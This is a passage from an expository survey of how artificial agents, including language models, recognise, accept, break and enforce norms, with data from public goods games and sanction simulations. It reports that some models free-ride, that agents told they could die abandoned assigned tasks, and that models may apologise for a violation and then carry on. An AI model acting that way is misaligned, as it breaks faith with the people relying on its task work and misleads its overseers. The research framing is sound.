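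If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, each contributed token returns only 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens is so 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, it loses 18 tokens, which is more than it gained by keeping them. But each of the six would prefer to keep its own token and leave the punishing to the other five.

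The table compares the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and two co-authors. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | near 0 in the final rounds |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
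| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini's written reasoning was that giving nothing maximised its payoff where nobody could punish it. The table covers models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer models have since surpassed. The figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each come from a single run.

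People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model rewarded more often than it punished. GPT-4o's agents gave more than two-thirds of their tokens even though they hardly punished at all, so actual penalties can't have done much to keep them contributing. The possibility of a penalty might have, but comparing the groups cannot show this because the agents chose which group to join. It is also unclear why medium-effort o3-mini's agents kept contributing about half their tokens, since they all joined the sanctioning group and punished fairly often relative to their rewards.

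Punishment had mixed results in other experiments. Anagnou and Salge describe a donor game by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents used costly punishment sparingly and did somewhat better with it, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that Qwen 2.5 models of every size kept their contributions steady or raised them over the rounds, whereas people's contributions usually fall. Punishment therefore has less decline to prevent in such models. *Guardrails Between Agents* reports a market of 18 agents where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly sanctions. Its own tests in a more open-ended society also favoured prevention over punishment.

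In all the games with tokens, agents learn from the prompt how their actions determine their payoffs. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) left this information out of the prompt in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents are villagers who fish from a shared lake that empties if they take too much, and the prompt includes the warning "When your payoff becomes negative, you die." In each round, an agent chooses how hard to fish, sees what some of the others did and earned, and may name one villager to penalise. It then revises its personal strategy, proposes a policy for the village in plain language and votes on the proposals.

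When fish stocks grew quickly, villages run by DeepSeek-R1 often lasted the full 50 rounds, while those run by GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 lasted around 30. To see what helped villages survive, Gupta and colleagues tested three of the models with parts of the design removed. Villages survived for 16.2 rounds on average with neither voting nor information about others' success, 17.6 with only the information and 27.1 with only the voting. Agreeing on an explicit policy seems to have contributed most to survival, though the benefit was much weaker for GPT-4o.

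Punishment was available in every version, so these comparisons do not show what it contributed. Gupta and colleagues switched it off halfway through a different simulation, and cooperation collapsed faster, but those agents followed numerical rules and were not language models. The prompt also tells villagers that they must pay to punish, while the paper's list of parameters sets the cost at zero. Nobody has yet shown that language models in this simulated lake keep to a policy because others might penalise them.

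### What a language model has to lose

The learning robot's deductions change the numbers that select its next action, but a language model may lose nothing when it is penalized. A token in a public goods game buys nothing, and a villager that "dies" drops out of the simulation. If a penalty still changes what the model does, the model has a stake in the sense used here, since it acts as if it cares. That stake could have come from the prompt or from the model's training.

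Anagnou and Salge call the first kind a context-level stake. It exists only while the text that describes it is in front of the model. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to maximise their units, so an agent that avoided fines was following an instruction. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no such goal, but they did explain the payoffs, and a model has probably read a great deal about public goods games. (When they disguised the game as a story, the two models they checked behaved in broadly the same way.)

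Anagnou and Salge call the second kind an emulated stake. Human writing contains many descriptions of people who fear fines, disgrace and death, and a model trained on it may continue the pattern when a prompt puts it in a similar position. In one simulation they discuss, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami told agents only that they would die if their energy ran out. Many agents then abandoned a task that took them through a deadly area, and compliance with the instructions fell to 33% with GPT-4o and several other models. Anagnou and Salge interpret this as imitation of how people write about death, and point out that the model has no body to keep alive.

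A penalty can also have consequences outside the conversation. Developers may train the model further on a record of its behaviour, marking some answers down. This is the value update at the charger on a far larger scale. It makes the penalised behaviour less likely, whether or not the model ever read about a penalty. Anagnou and Salge accept such training as an unusual form of social maintenance. Someone who trains a dog with treats uses a desire the dog already has, whereas the developer supplies the model's reward along with the lesson. When training ends, the reward stops and the model keeps only the habit.

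Withdrawing a model from service doesn't change its parameters, so the model learns nothing from it. Withdrawal can influence the model only as a threat, and only if the model already acts as if being withdrawn matters.

### How to tell the stakes apart

An experimenter can separate these possibilities by changing one thing at a time. The table shows what should happen in each case if only one of them were at work.

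| Change | Loss described in the prompt | Stake imitated from training data | Effect of later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every mention of payoffs, but leave the social situation | The response disappears | The response remains | Behaviour learned in training remains |
| Keep the size of the loss, but call it a "fee" instead of a "fine" | Little changes | The response may change | Nothing changes, if the training is the same |
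| Penalise an act in training without telling the model | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Later conversations change |

Some results already bear on the first row. Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Bito and colleagues (2026), who had models vote in a simulated meeting on questions with no right answer. Five of the six models agreed with the majority more often when the vote was public, when it would count in a performance review, or when they would have to keep working with the others. The prompt gave no score for agreeing, so the models seem to have already had a concern for approval. The concern is still imitated, but other agents could act on it by rewarding or punishing the models.

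An agent's response to the size of a loss can also help show why it changes its behaviour. In the public goods game, six punishment tokens are enough to make holding back unprofitable, so an agent that cared only about tokens should start contributing at about that point. A model that imitates an indignant or embarrassed person might react as strongly to one token as to ten. *Outraged AI* (2025) gives some support for this among enforcers. Models watched one player divide money with another and could pay to punish an unfair division, and emotion influenced their choices more than cost did. Teo's Qwen models also ignored how many rounds were left and kept contributing in the last one, when a strict maximiser would have held back. But Teo cites a larger benchmark by Affonso in which models did defect at the end, so this may depend on the model.

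Comparing a model before and after its developers fine-tune it can show where a stake came from. In Zhu and colleagues' conformity experiment, fine-tuning models to follow instructions reduced their tendency to side with a wrong majority, sharply for Gemma-2 and Llama-3 but only slightly for Mistral and Qwen2. This suggests that the tendency came from the human text the models were first trained on. Researchers can't make this comparison with people because they can't undo a person's upbringing.

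To study real consequences, an experimenter would have to vary what the model is told separately from what actually happens to it. Some copies would read that developers will train them on the conversation, and others would not. The developers would then train half of each group. Any difference between the groups during the conversation could come only from the announcement, because the training has not yet happened. If the trained copies behave differently from the untrained ones in later conversations, regardless of what they read beforehand, the penalty works on them as it does on the learning robot.

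In all of these tests, the experimenter has to record what the model does, not what it says. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to improve, then carry on as before. If the manager doubles the fine and the robot apologises more warmly but stays at the charger, the fine has not affected anything the robot has a stake in.

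## What it takes to recognise, accept or refuse an obligation

A robot that learns from penalties can stop overstaying without ever finding out that there is a rule. In *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998), Conte, Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum described an agent at the other extreme, which acts on a norm only after it has recognised the norm and found a reason to go along with it. They called such an agent norm-autonomous. It can do four things:

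1. recognise a norm as a norm;
2. accept the norm or reject it;
3. obey the norm or violate it;
4. hold others to the norm, by repeating it to them, watching what they do and responding.

An agent may have one of these abilities without the next. An agent that has them all may still, for example, recognise the charger rule and reject it, or accept the rule and break it.

### Recognising a norm

Suppose a robot that has charged to 85% receives the message "Robots above 80% must leave when another is waiting". So far this is only a candidate norm, because it may have come from the fleet's manager, a faulty transmitter, or the waiting robot, which would get the charger if the first robot left.

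The robot first checks whether the candidate norm follows from one it already knows. If it knows that robots must not block shared equipment, the charger rule is an application of that norm, and it doesn't matter who sent the message. If the candidate doesn't follow from anything the robot knows, the robot checks who sent the message. The manager is entitled to set rules for the chargers, but the robot in the queue isn't, so the same words from that robot are only a request.

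If the candidate passes either check, the robot forms a normative belief. Castelfranchi writes the core of such a belief roughly as follows:

Bel*ₓ*(Goal*ᵧ*(for any *z* in *C*, *z* does *A*))

Agent *x* believes that *y* wants every member of the class *C* to do *A*. At the charger, *x* is the robot, *y* is the manager, *C* is the fleet and *A* is leaving when the rule's conditions hold. The robot still has to work out that it belongs to *C* and that the conditions hold now. This is a norm rather than a personal demand because the manager wants every robot in the same position to leave.

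Both checks depend on a norm or authority the robot already accepts, so a designer has to supply at least one to start from.

### Accepting a norm

The normative belief doesn't yet move the robot. Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum held that an autonomous agent takes on a goal from outside only if it believes that doing so serves a goal it already has. In simplified notation, their rule for norms is:

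Bel*ₓ*(O*ₓ*(*q*)) ∧ Goal*ₓ*(*p*) ∧ Bel*ₓ*(obeying O*ₓ*(*q*) serves *p*) → NGoal*ₓ*(*q*)

If an agent believes that it has an obligation to bring about some result, and that obeying would serve one of its goals, it forms the normative goal of bringing about that result.

For the robot at the charger, *q* is "I have left the charger". Suppose its designers gave it the goal *p* that the whole fleet's parcels arrive on time. It believes that a robot waiting with a low battery will deliver late, so it believes that obeying serves *p* and forms the normative goal of leaving. Now suppose a second charger is free next to the first. The robot still believes that the rule applies to it, but it no longer believes that leaving helps any parcel arrive on time, so it has no reason to accept the rule and forms no normative goal. On this account, the robot still has the obligation, because rejecting a norm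 does not cancel it.

The manager could change this by attaching a penalty of ten credits. Obeying would then serve another of the robot's goals, which is to keep its credits. The rule in symbols treats both cases alike, because it places no limit on what *p* can be.

A normative goal also differs from an ordinary one in what keeps it going. Castelfranchi defines the adoption of another agent's goal in this way:

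GoalAdopt(*x*, *y*, *p*) = R-Goal(*x*, *p*, Bel(*x*, Goal(*y*, *p*)))

"R-Goal" stands for a goal that depends on a belief. Agent *x* wants *p* because, and only as long as, it believes that *y* wants *p*. If the manager withdraws the charger rule, a robot that had merely adopted the manager's goal drops that goal. An agent may adopt another's goal out of self-interest, as when a baker makes the bread a customer wants because the customer will pay for it.

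### Accepting a norm without obeying it

*Deliberative Normative Agents* (Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues, 2000) proposes a design in which an agent represents norms explicitly and can decide to break even those it has accepted. Norms in this design operate above the level of individual goals, influencing which goals the agent generates, which of these it pursues and which plans it chooses. A robot that has accepted the charger rule might therefore avoid planning a long charge at a busy time, even before another robot is waiting.

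The BOID architecture, from 2001, focuses on conflicts. It adds obligations to the beliefs, desires and intentions of the BDI model and keeps them in a separate component. Suppose an agent wants to smoke after dinner but is obliged not to smoke in the restaurant. If a designer stored both demands in one set of logical statements, the set would contain a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. With separate components, the agent can represent both demands and let one override the other. The order of priority between the components determines whether the agent is selfish or social, in the same sense as in Alechina and colleagues' language.

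Some researchers objected to the extra component, arguing that programs already do what their designers consider ideal and so don't need explicit norms. Others replied that an autonomous agent may break a rule, so its designer must represent the rule separately from the agent's behaviour. However, the BOID design takes obligations as given and has no step for determining where they came from. It therefore covers only what happens after the recognition that Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum described.

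Obeying may also require actions that were not in the agent's plan. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues use the example of an agent that travels to work by train. Its plan is to go to the station, board, wait and get off. A norm requires passengers to have a ticket, and those without one risk a fine. The designer turns the norm into a goal with three possible plans: ride without a ticket, buy a ticket, or do nothing because the norm doesn't apply. A link from the travel plan triggers this goal while the agent can still buy a ticket.

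Each plan comes with a description of what matters about it. Riding without a ticket is described by the expected cost of the fine and a loss of reputation, and buying one by the ticket's price and a contribution to the public good. The agent chooses according to its preferences between these descriptions and does not have to reduce each to a single score. It can also consider the norm before reaching this choice, and may decide to walk instead.

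Winikoff and colleagues found prohibitions on states harder to handle than prohibitions on actions. An agent that must not make phone calls on the train can check each call before making it. If it must not be on the train without a ticket, it has to foresee which of its actions would lead to that state, which ordinary BDI platforms don't do. The researchers' practical solution is to forbid boarding without a ticket. This works less well at the charger, where a robot may enter the forbidden state without doing anything, because another robot joins the queue.

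### Working out a norm that nobody has announced

So far, somebody has told the robot the rule, but an agent that joins an unfamiliar group may have to infer the group's norms from what it sees. Researchers call this norm identification. An algorithm from 2010, Obligation Norm Inference, does this in a simulated restaurant. The observing agent records customers as they arrive, order, eat, pay, tip and leave. Sometimes a waiter yells at a customer who has not tipped.

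Prohibitions are easier to infer, because the forbidden act is somewhere in the record before the yell. With an obligation, the waiter reacts to something that did *not* happen, and a great many things did not happen. The customer didn't tip, but didn't sing either. The algorithm uses data mining to compare sequences of events and find what is missing when a sanction follows. If customers who tip escape the yelling and those who don't tip are yelled at, tipping becomes a candidate norm. Should the sanctions stop, the agent later deletes the norm. (The algorithm presupposes that the agent can already recognise yelling as a sanction.)

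In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that earlier methods that learn from compliant behaviour fail where most agents break the norm, and those that learn from violations fail where most agents obey it. Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives, can use both compliance and violations.

Consider a robot that watches a charger and wonders whether a rule exists. Suppose that with a rule, 90% of robots would leave on time, and the waiting robot would sound its horn at 60% of the others. Without a rule, half would happen to leave, and a waiting robot would sound its horn at 1% of those that stayed. The evidence then counts as follows:

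| Observation | Probability with a rule | Probability without a rule | Effect on the odds of a rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The robot leaves on time | 0.90 | 0.50 | × 1.8 |
| The robot overstays and hears a horn | 0.06 | 0.005 | × 12 |
| The robot overstays and hears nothing | 0.04 | 0.495 | × 0.08 |

Four prompt departures together multiply the odds by about 10.5, and one overstay followed by a horn is stronger evidence than that. The horn hardly ever sounds in an obedient fleet, but the observer can still become confident by watching enough robots leave promptly.

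Both methods still need the check on authority. Like the classifier that Vinitsky and colleagues trained, an observer in the restaurant could take a gang's demands for money to be a norm. To avoid this, it needs to know whether the people shouting are entitled to the money, or at least whether others in the group think so.

### What the belief has to contain

"Leave above 80% if another robot is waiting" is an unusually clear-cut norm. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) examines what an agent would have to represent to handle the norms of everyday human life. It defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that the others follow it. Queuing for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference,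 because nobody demands it of anyone else.

On this definition, an agent has a norm representation only if it knows that people in the community follow the instruction and that they demand this of one another. To comply, it must also try to follow the instruction *because* of those facts. The penalty robot would not count as complying if it left only to keep its credits. Malle and colleagues also differ from Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum about new rules. If the manager announced the charger rule this morning and no robot has yet had to follow it, the rule does not yet meet Malle and colleagues' definition, because the community does not yet follow it. For Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum, an announcement by somebody entitled to make it is enough for the robot to recognise a norm.

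Malle and colleagues list six properties of human norms, each of which makes a demand on an artificial agent:

| Property of human norms | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| They prescribe, prohibit or permit | A link to planning: prescriptions create goals, prohibitions stop them, permissions leave them in place |
| They depend on context | A way to recognise the situation and call up the norms that belong to it |
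| Most people follow them | An estimate of how many do |
| They vary in strength, from "suggested" to "required" | An estimate of how strongly the community demands the action |
| They conflict | A way to break the weaker norm when it cannot keep both |
| They come in connected groups | A structure that activates related norms together |

Context is probably the most demanding item. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene. An agent therefore needs more than a short list of general rules. It also cannot check each possible action against every norm it knows, because the number of comparisons would grow too large. Malle and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to a limited setting, such as a nursing home, and having it compare a new goal with the duties for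 that setting. The agent could ask for guidance if it found no match.

They write a norm as 𝔻(*A*, *C*), where *A* is the action, *C* the context, and 𝔻 a number from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). One proposal they describe represents the share of people who follow the norm by the width of an interval around this number. This confuses what the norm demands with how many people comply, which they themselves distinguish. Drivers may know exactly how firmly the law demands that they keep to a speed limit, even if most of them ignore it. A wide interval would wrongly represent that demand as uncertain.

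In 2019, Malle and colleagues considered artificial agents unable to recognise from a scene who is doing what to whom, and in what role. Models that take both text and images can now do much of this. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five such models on 30 short stories and 30 four-panel comic strips based on the same stories. The stories covered five norms, such as knocking before entering and keeping one's place in a queue. In some versions, a character obeyed the norm, with or without praise. In others, a character broke it, and bystanders ignored the offence, gave gentle advice or scolded the offender. In the most complicated version, somebody also punished the bystanders who had ignored the offence.

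The models answered eight questions about each story, including what the norm was, whom it applied to and whether anyone had broken it. On average, their answers matched the researchers' own 95.33% of the time with text and 83.58% with images. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% on text and 92.5% on images. All the models had the most trouble with the stories about punished bystanders, where the median accuracy for text and images together was 75%, compared with 95.8% for simpler violations. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since outperformed them.

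These scores are less impressive than they look, because six of the questions are yes-or-no and the right answer is "no" for most versions of the story. A program that always answered "no" would get 69% of those six right. The prompt also includes the question "What is the norm?", which reveals that there is one to find, a hint that a robot in a corridor doesn't get. And since the models only read about other people's conduct, the test measures whether they recognise a norm, not whether they would accept it as their own or act on it.

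### Following a norm for its own sake

Under Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum's rule, an agent accepts a norm only if obeying it serves one of the agent's goals. But people often seem to follow norms without any further aim. Someone who finds a wallet, for example, may return it simply because one ought to. Psychologists say such a person has internalised the norm.

Castelfranchi's later account stresses that people should ideally obey a norm out of respect for it and its authority, in addition to behaving correctly and having the right goal. He gives the example of a pregnant woman on a bus who believes she has a right to a seat. If a passenger gets up because he has reached his stop, because he pities her or because she offers him two dollars, she gets the seat, but he has not acknowledged her right to it. She owes him thanks if he acted out of pity, but nothing if he respected her right.

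This need not contradict the rule for accepting norms, because the agent may have a standing goal of respecting legitimate norms, and obeying the charger rule serves that goal. But if we may add such a goal whenever an agent obeys for no other reason, the acceptance rule can never be wrong, and we can't use it to predict which norms an agent will accept. The goal explains the agent's obedience only if we can find evidence of it elsewhere. For example, an agent that respects the manager's norms in general should also accept a new rule about the lifts, even if that rule serves none of its other goals.

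Internalisation can also mean that the agent has come to want what the norm requires. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan describe a scale with four levels. At the lowest, people obey only because of external rewards and penalties. At the second, they obey to avoid shame or to feel pride. At the third, they accept the value behind the norm, as when someone exercises because health matters. At the highest, the norm has become part of who they are. An obligation in BOID's separate component reaches only the second level, since it remains an outside demand that competes with the agent's desires. To represent full internalisation, a designer would have to let the obligation become one of those desires.

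Three robots that all leave the charger at 85% illustrate the possibilities:

| Why the robot leaves | The manager abolishes the penalty | The manager repeals the rule | The manager adds a rule about lifts, with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep its credits | It may stay | It may stay | It ignores the new rule |
| To respect the manager's norms | It leaves | It may stay | It accepts the new rule |
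| Because it has come to want the charger free for others | It leaves | It leaves | It accepts the rule only if the rule serves something it wants |

The robot in the last row is the real exception to the rule stated in symbols. It no longer needs a belief about an obligation, or a further goal that obeying would serve. Because it has completely internalised the norm, the norm plays no part in its choice, and its compliance, in the sense used here, has turned back into conformity. The robot resembles an agent built with the goal from the start, except that it acquired the goal through a norm. Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum's rule therefore accounts for how an agent accepts a norm, but not for everything that can happen to the norm afterwards.

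The two research traditions also use "autonomy" in nearly opposite ways. In software design, an agent is autonomous if it treats norms as separate from its own goals and can refuse them. For Deci and Ryan, people become more autonomous as they make a norm their own. A designer who wants dependable robots may prefer Deci and Ryan's kind. But a robot that has come to want the charger free will keep acting on that desire after the rule is repealed, until somebody changes what it wants.

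Castelfranchi argues that internalised norms have the practical advantage of needing little surveillance, since nobody can easily hide from themselves. He also sees a danger in obeying rules without understanding them. A child brushes his teeth because his mother says so, without knowing about tooth decay, and citizens often obey laws whose purpose they don't understand. Such obedience saves everyone the effort of working out what each rule is for, but those who obey may fail to notice when a rule serves only the people who made it.

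### Giving reasons for a violation

An agent that can refuse a norm may have to explain why it did. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that detecting violations is not enough, because the right response depends on the agent's reasons. They distinguish four kinds of disobedience:

| Kind | Example | What the agent can offer | Its attitude to being seen and sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | An explanation or excuse, but no justification | It hides the violation and hopes to escape the sanction, or finds it worth the price |
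| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | A justification | It doesn't mind being seen and expects no sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post images that a platform bans, such as breast self-examinations | An explanation of why the norm should change | They act in public and accept the sanction |
| Trolling | A car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | Nothing | It wants both an audience and the sanction |

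A justification, in their terms, is a reason why the agent should not be sanctioned. An excuse is a claim that obeying was outside the agent's control, so it suits unintentional violations best. The robot with dust on its queue sensor has an excuse, but someone else would have to offer it.

The agent decides whether to disobey by comparing its options in pairs. Slavkovik and colleagues borrow a model from the philosopher Chris Tucker in which each reason has two weights. The *justifying* weight measures how far the reason supports an option, and the *requiring* weight measures how far it counts against choosing the alternative. An option is acceptable if its total justifying weight is at least as great as the total requiring weight of the reasons for the alternative.

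Take a robot at 85% that needs more charge to deliver medicine tonight. The weights here are invented for illustration:

| Reason | Supports | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A patient needs the medicine tonight | Staying | 5 | 4 |
| Another robot is waiting | Leaving | 2 | 2 |
| Overstaying costs ten credits | Leaving | 1 | 1 |

Staying is acceptable because its justifying weight of 5 exceeds the requiring weight of 3 for leaving. Leaving is unacceptable because its justifying weight of 3 is less than the requiring weight of 4 for staying, so the robot ought to stay. Suppose the medicine were instead a parcel that would please a customer if it came early, and this reason to stay had a justifying weight of 4 and a requiring weight of 0. Both options would then be acceptable, so the robot would do nothing wrong by leaving. A planner that added everything into one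 score would rank staying above leaving, 4 to 3, and could not represent the choice as optional.

The model's result depends heavily on numbers that somebody has to supply. In Slavkovik and colleagues' example, an activist compares open protest with obeying the platform's rule. Obeying is unacceptable by 5 to 4, but one more point of justifying weight for avoiding a ban would make it acceptable. They offer the model as a conceptual proposal and did not test it on working agents.

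The institution in their design also checks the reason an agent gives afterwards. It accepts a reason that is relevant to the violation, fits the agent's account of events and does not contradict reliable evidence. It would reject a robot's claim of an urgent delivery if the robot were carrying an empty box. But suppose an engineer scripts the two-reflex robot, which freezes whenever somebody moves behind it, to report "urgent medicine" whenever it overstays with medicine on board. The report could pass every check even though the medicine was not why the robot stayed.

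The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg faced a related difficulty when he studied moral development. He asked children and young adults whether a man should steal a medicine that his wife needs to survive. He cared more about their reasons than their answers, since younger children tended to mention the police and some older ones the value of life. With a robot, the manager can also test a reason by changing the circumstances. If the robot still freezes after somebody has taken the medicine out of its hold, it was not freezing because of the medicine.

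## Penalties that also tell the violator about the norm

Suppose a robot overstays at the charger because it thinks the rule exempts urgent deliveries. If the manager deducts ten credits without explanation, the robot may attribute the loss to a billing error and keep misreading the rule. If the manager adds that the rule has no such exception and that the robot should leave next time, one penalty may be enough to correct the mistake.

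*A cognitive model of punishment* (Giardini, Andrighetto and Conte, 2010) treats punishment and sanction as different mechanisms. Punishment only makes an act less advantageous to the offender. A sanction does this too, but whoever imposes it also wants the offender to understand that a norm exists, that the act broke it, and that the offender should respect it in future. "Sanction" usually means any penalty for a violation, but the rest of this section uses it in the narrower sense and uses "penalty" for both.

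### Motives behind a penalty

Giardini and colleagues tell the mechanisms apart by what the enforcer believes and what the enforcer wants to change in the offender's mind. They include revenge for comparison:

| Response | What the enforcer believes | What the offender should come to believe | What the offender should come to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | The offender harmed me on purpose | This person hits back | Nothing in particular |
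| Punishment | The offender may do it again | Doing it again will cost me | To avoid the cost |
| Sanction | The offender broke a norm | There is a norm, and I broke it | To respect the norm, and not only to avoid the cost |

Revenge may deter further attacks, but the avenger need not intend it to. A punisher aims to deter the offender by giving them a belief that works together with their existing goal of avoiding harm. This requires no norm, so a gang leader can punish just as a judge can. A sanctioner aims to create or strengthen a normative belief in the offender and any onlookers, which Giardini and colleagues call a pedagogic goal.

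Penalising people to make them follow a norm for its own sake is somewhat odd, though parents and teachers do it all the time. Giardini and colleagues suggest that people can come to enforce a norm on themselves, through guilt and self-esteem, after others have enforced it on them, but they leave open how this happens. The sanctioner can also fail, because an offender may fully understand the message and still obey only to avoid the next penalty.

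### Reading the message

If the manager sends a message with each deduction, the wired robot still does nothing new. The learning robot lowers its estimate for staying by exactly as much as it would have done without the message. To get more out of a sanction than the loss of ten credits, a robot has to do three things:

- **Recognise disapproval.** It has to understand that somebody objects to what it did, and that the ten credits are not a bill.
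- **Link the disapproval to a norm.** It has to work out which of its acts was wrong, and which general rule made it wrong.
- **Update its normative beliefs.** It may add a rule it did not know, correct one it had misread, or conclude that the fleet takes the rule more seriously than it had thought.

A clear message makes the second step much easier. A manager who deducts credits at midnight can name the overstay at three o'clock, which solves the credit assignment problem that the learning robot cannot solve alone. Other robots that receive the message can learn from it without losing credits.

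### A simulation of punishment and sanction

Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (2011), built agents that can read such messages. In each step, the program pairs neighbouring agents at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that cooperated can then penalise a partner that defected.

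With a penalty of 3, a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. As at the charger, an uncertain penalty deters less. A penalty of 3 deters defection only if the chance of receiving it is above two-thirds, and a penalty of 5 only if the chance is above two-fifths.

Two drives determine how likely an agent is to cooperate. The self-interested drive changes with the agent's latest reward:

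SIDₜ = SIDₜ₋₁ + *D* × (*R*ₜ − *R*ₜ₋₁) / (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *R* is the reward, and *D* is +1 if the agent cooperated and −1 if it defected. An agent that defects and earns less than last time therefore becomes more inclined to cooperate. The normative drive starts once the agent has recognised the norm, which requires hearing at least two messages about it and observing ten acts that follow or defend it. The messages count only if they come from agents that cooperate themselves, a crude version of the check on authority.

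The strength of the normative drive depends on the norm's salience, meaning how important and active the norm seems to be in the group. Each agent keeps its own estimate between 0 and 1. With the weights that Villatoro and colleagues chose, the update is:

Salₜ = Salₜ₋₁ + (*C* + 0.33*O* − 0.66*N* + 0.33*P* + 0.99*S* + 0.99*E*) / (α × φ)

*C* is +0.99 if the agent itself cooperated and −0.99 if it defected. The other letters count what the agent has registered: others complying (*O*), defectors going unpunished (*N*), punishments (*P*), sanctions (*S*) and explicit reminders of the norm (*E*). Penalties are included whether the agent gave, received or only saw them. The sum is divided by the number of neighbours (α) and a scaling constant (φ).

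Villatoro and colleagues compared populations that could only punish with populations where agents that had recognised the norm could sanction. Some agents held the norm from the start, with a salience of 0.8. They also tested a version in which agents lowered the penalty when the number of defectors fell and raised it by 0.1 otherwise. The table gives averages per step.

| Condition | Penalties | Size of each penalty | Social cost |
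|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Punishment, fixed size | 4.87 | 5.00 | 24.4 |
| Punishment, adjusted size | 2.11 | 5.16 | 10.9 |
| Sanction, fixed size | 1.59 | 5.00 | 7.9 |
| Sanction, adjusted size | 1.16 | 3.70 | 4.3 |

The social cost is the number of penalties multiplied by their size. With the size fixed, sanctions had a lower social cost only because agents needed fewer of them. Villatoro and colleagues write that sanctions reduced the cost by 32%, but in their figures it fell *to* 32.5% of its former level, a reduction of about two-thirds.

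Adjusting the size of the penalty roughly halved the social cost in both cases. The average sanction became smaller, but the average punishment did not, because defection in the punished population rose and fell in a cycle. As defectors became rarer, agents lowered the penalty until defecting was advantageous again. The defectors then came back, and agents raised the penalty. In the sanctioned population, the norm's salience kept many agents cooperating even when penalties were small.

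Villatoro and colleagues then ran the adjusted versions for 5,000 steps and added new free riders. The sanctioned population kept cooperating at a high rate with up to 200 of them. With punishment alone, 100 were enough to make cooperation collapse.

### How much of the result is built in

A sanction adds three times as much to salience as a punishment does, because the designers gave it a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.33. If an agent defects once and is punished once, the sum in the formula changes by −0.99 + 0.33 = −0.66, so the norm seems less important to the offender afterwards. If the agent is sanctioned instead, the defection and the sanction cancel out exactly. The simulation works out what would follow for a whole population if messages make norms more salient. It assumes this effect, so it cannot show that the effect exists.

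The assumption has some support. Villatoro and colleagues say they tuned the weights with data from joint work with experimental economists. Andrighetto and Villatoro, in *The Normative Power of Sanction. A Simulation Model*, describe a closely related model and take its weights from research by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied how drawing attention to a norm affects littering. But the size of the benefit differs between the two models. In Andrighetto and Villatoro's version, sanctions reduced the total cost by only 17%, from 62,300 to 51,515. Small penalties of 3 secured cooperation in that version only if at least 70 of the 100 agents held the norm from the start, while Villatoro and colleagues needed only 10 such agents.

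The test with free riders has a further problem. In this model, agents become less willing to punish as the number of defectors rises, whereas their willingness to sanction depends on salience. Cooperation may therefore have collapsed partly because agents punished less when defectors suddenly became numerous, and not only because the penalties carried no message. Rerunning the model with equal weights and the same rule for when to penalise would separate these effects.

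### The same comparison with people

In *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) tested the idea on 144 students in Valencia, whose responses to messages were not set by a programmer. The students played a public goods game in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds, and each could contribute up to 20 tokens per round. In rounds 11 to 20, members of some groups could punish each other, spending 1 token to deduct 3 from the target. Members of other groups could send a message of the form "One should contribute X" and give one of three reasons, which were that everyone would be better off, that it is what one should do, or that there would be consequences otherwise. A third set of groups could do both.

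| Average contribution | Punishment only | Message only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rounds 1–10, before enforcement | 6.25 | 8.33 | 8.23 |
| Rounds 16–20, during enforcement | 10.65 | 9.90 | 14.46 |
| Rounds 21–30, after enforcement | 3.75 | 5.05 | 9.08 |

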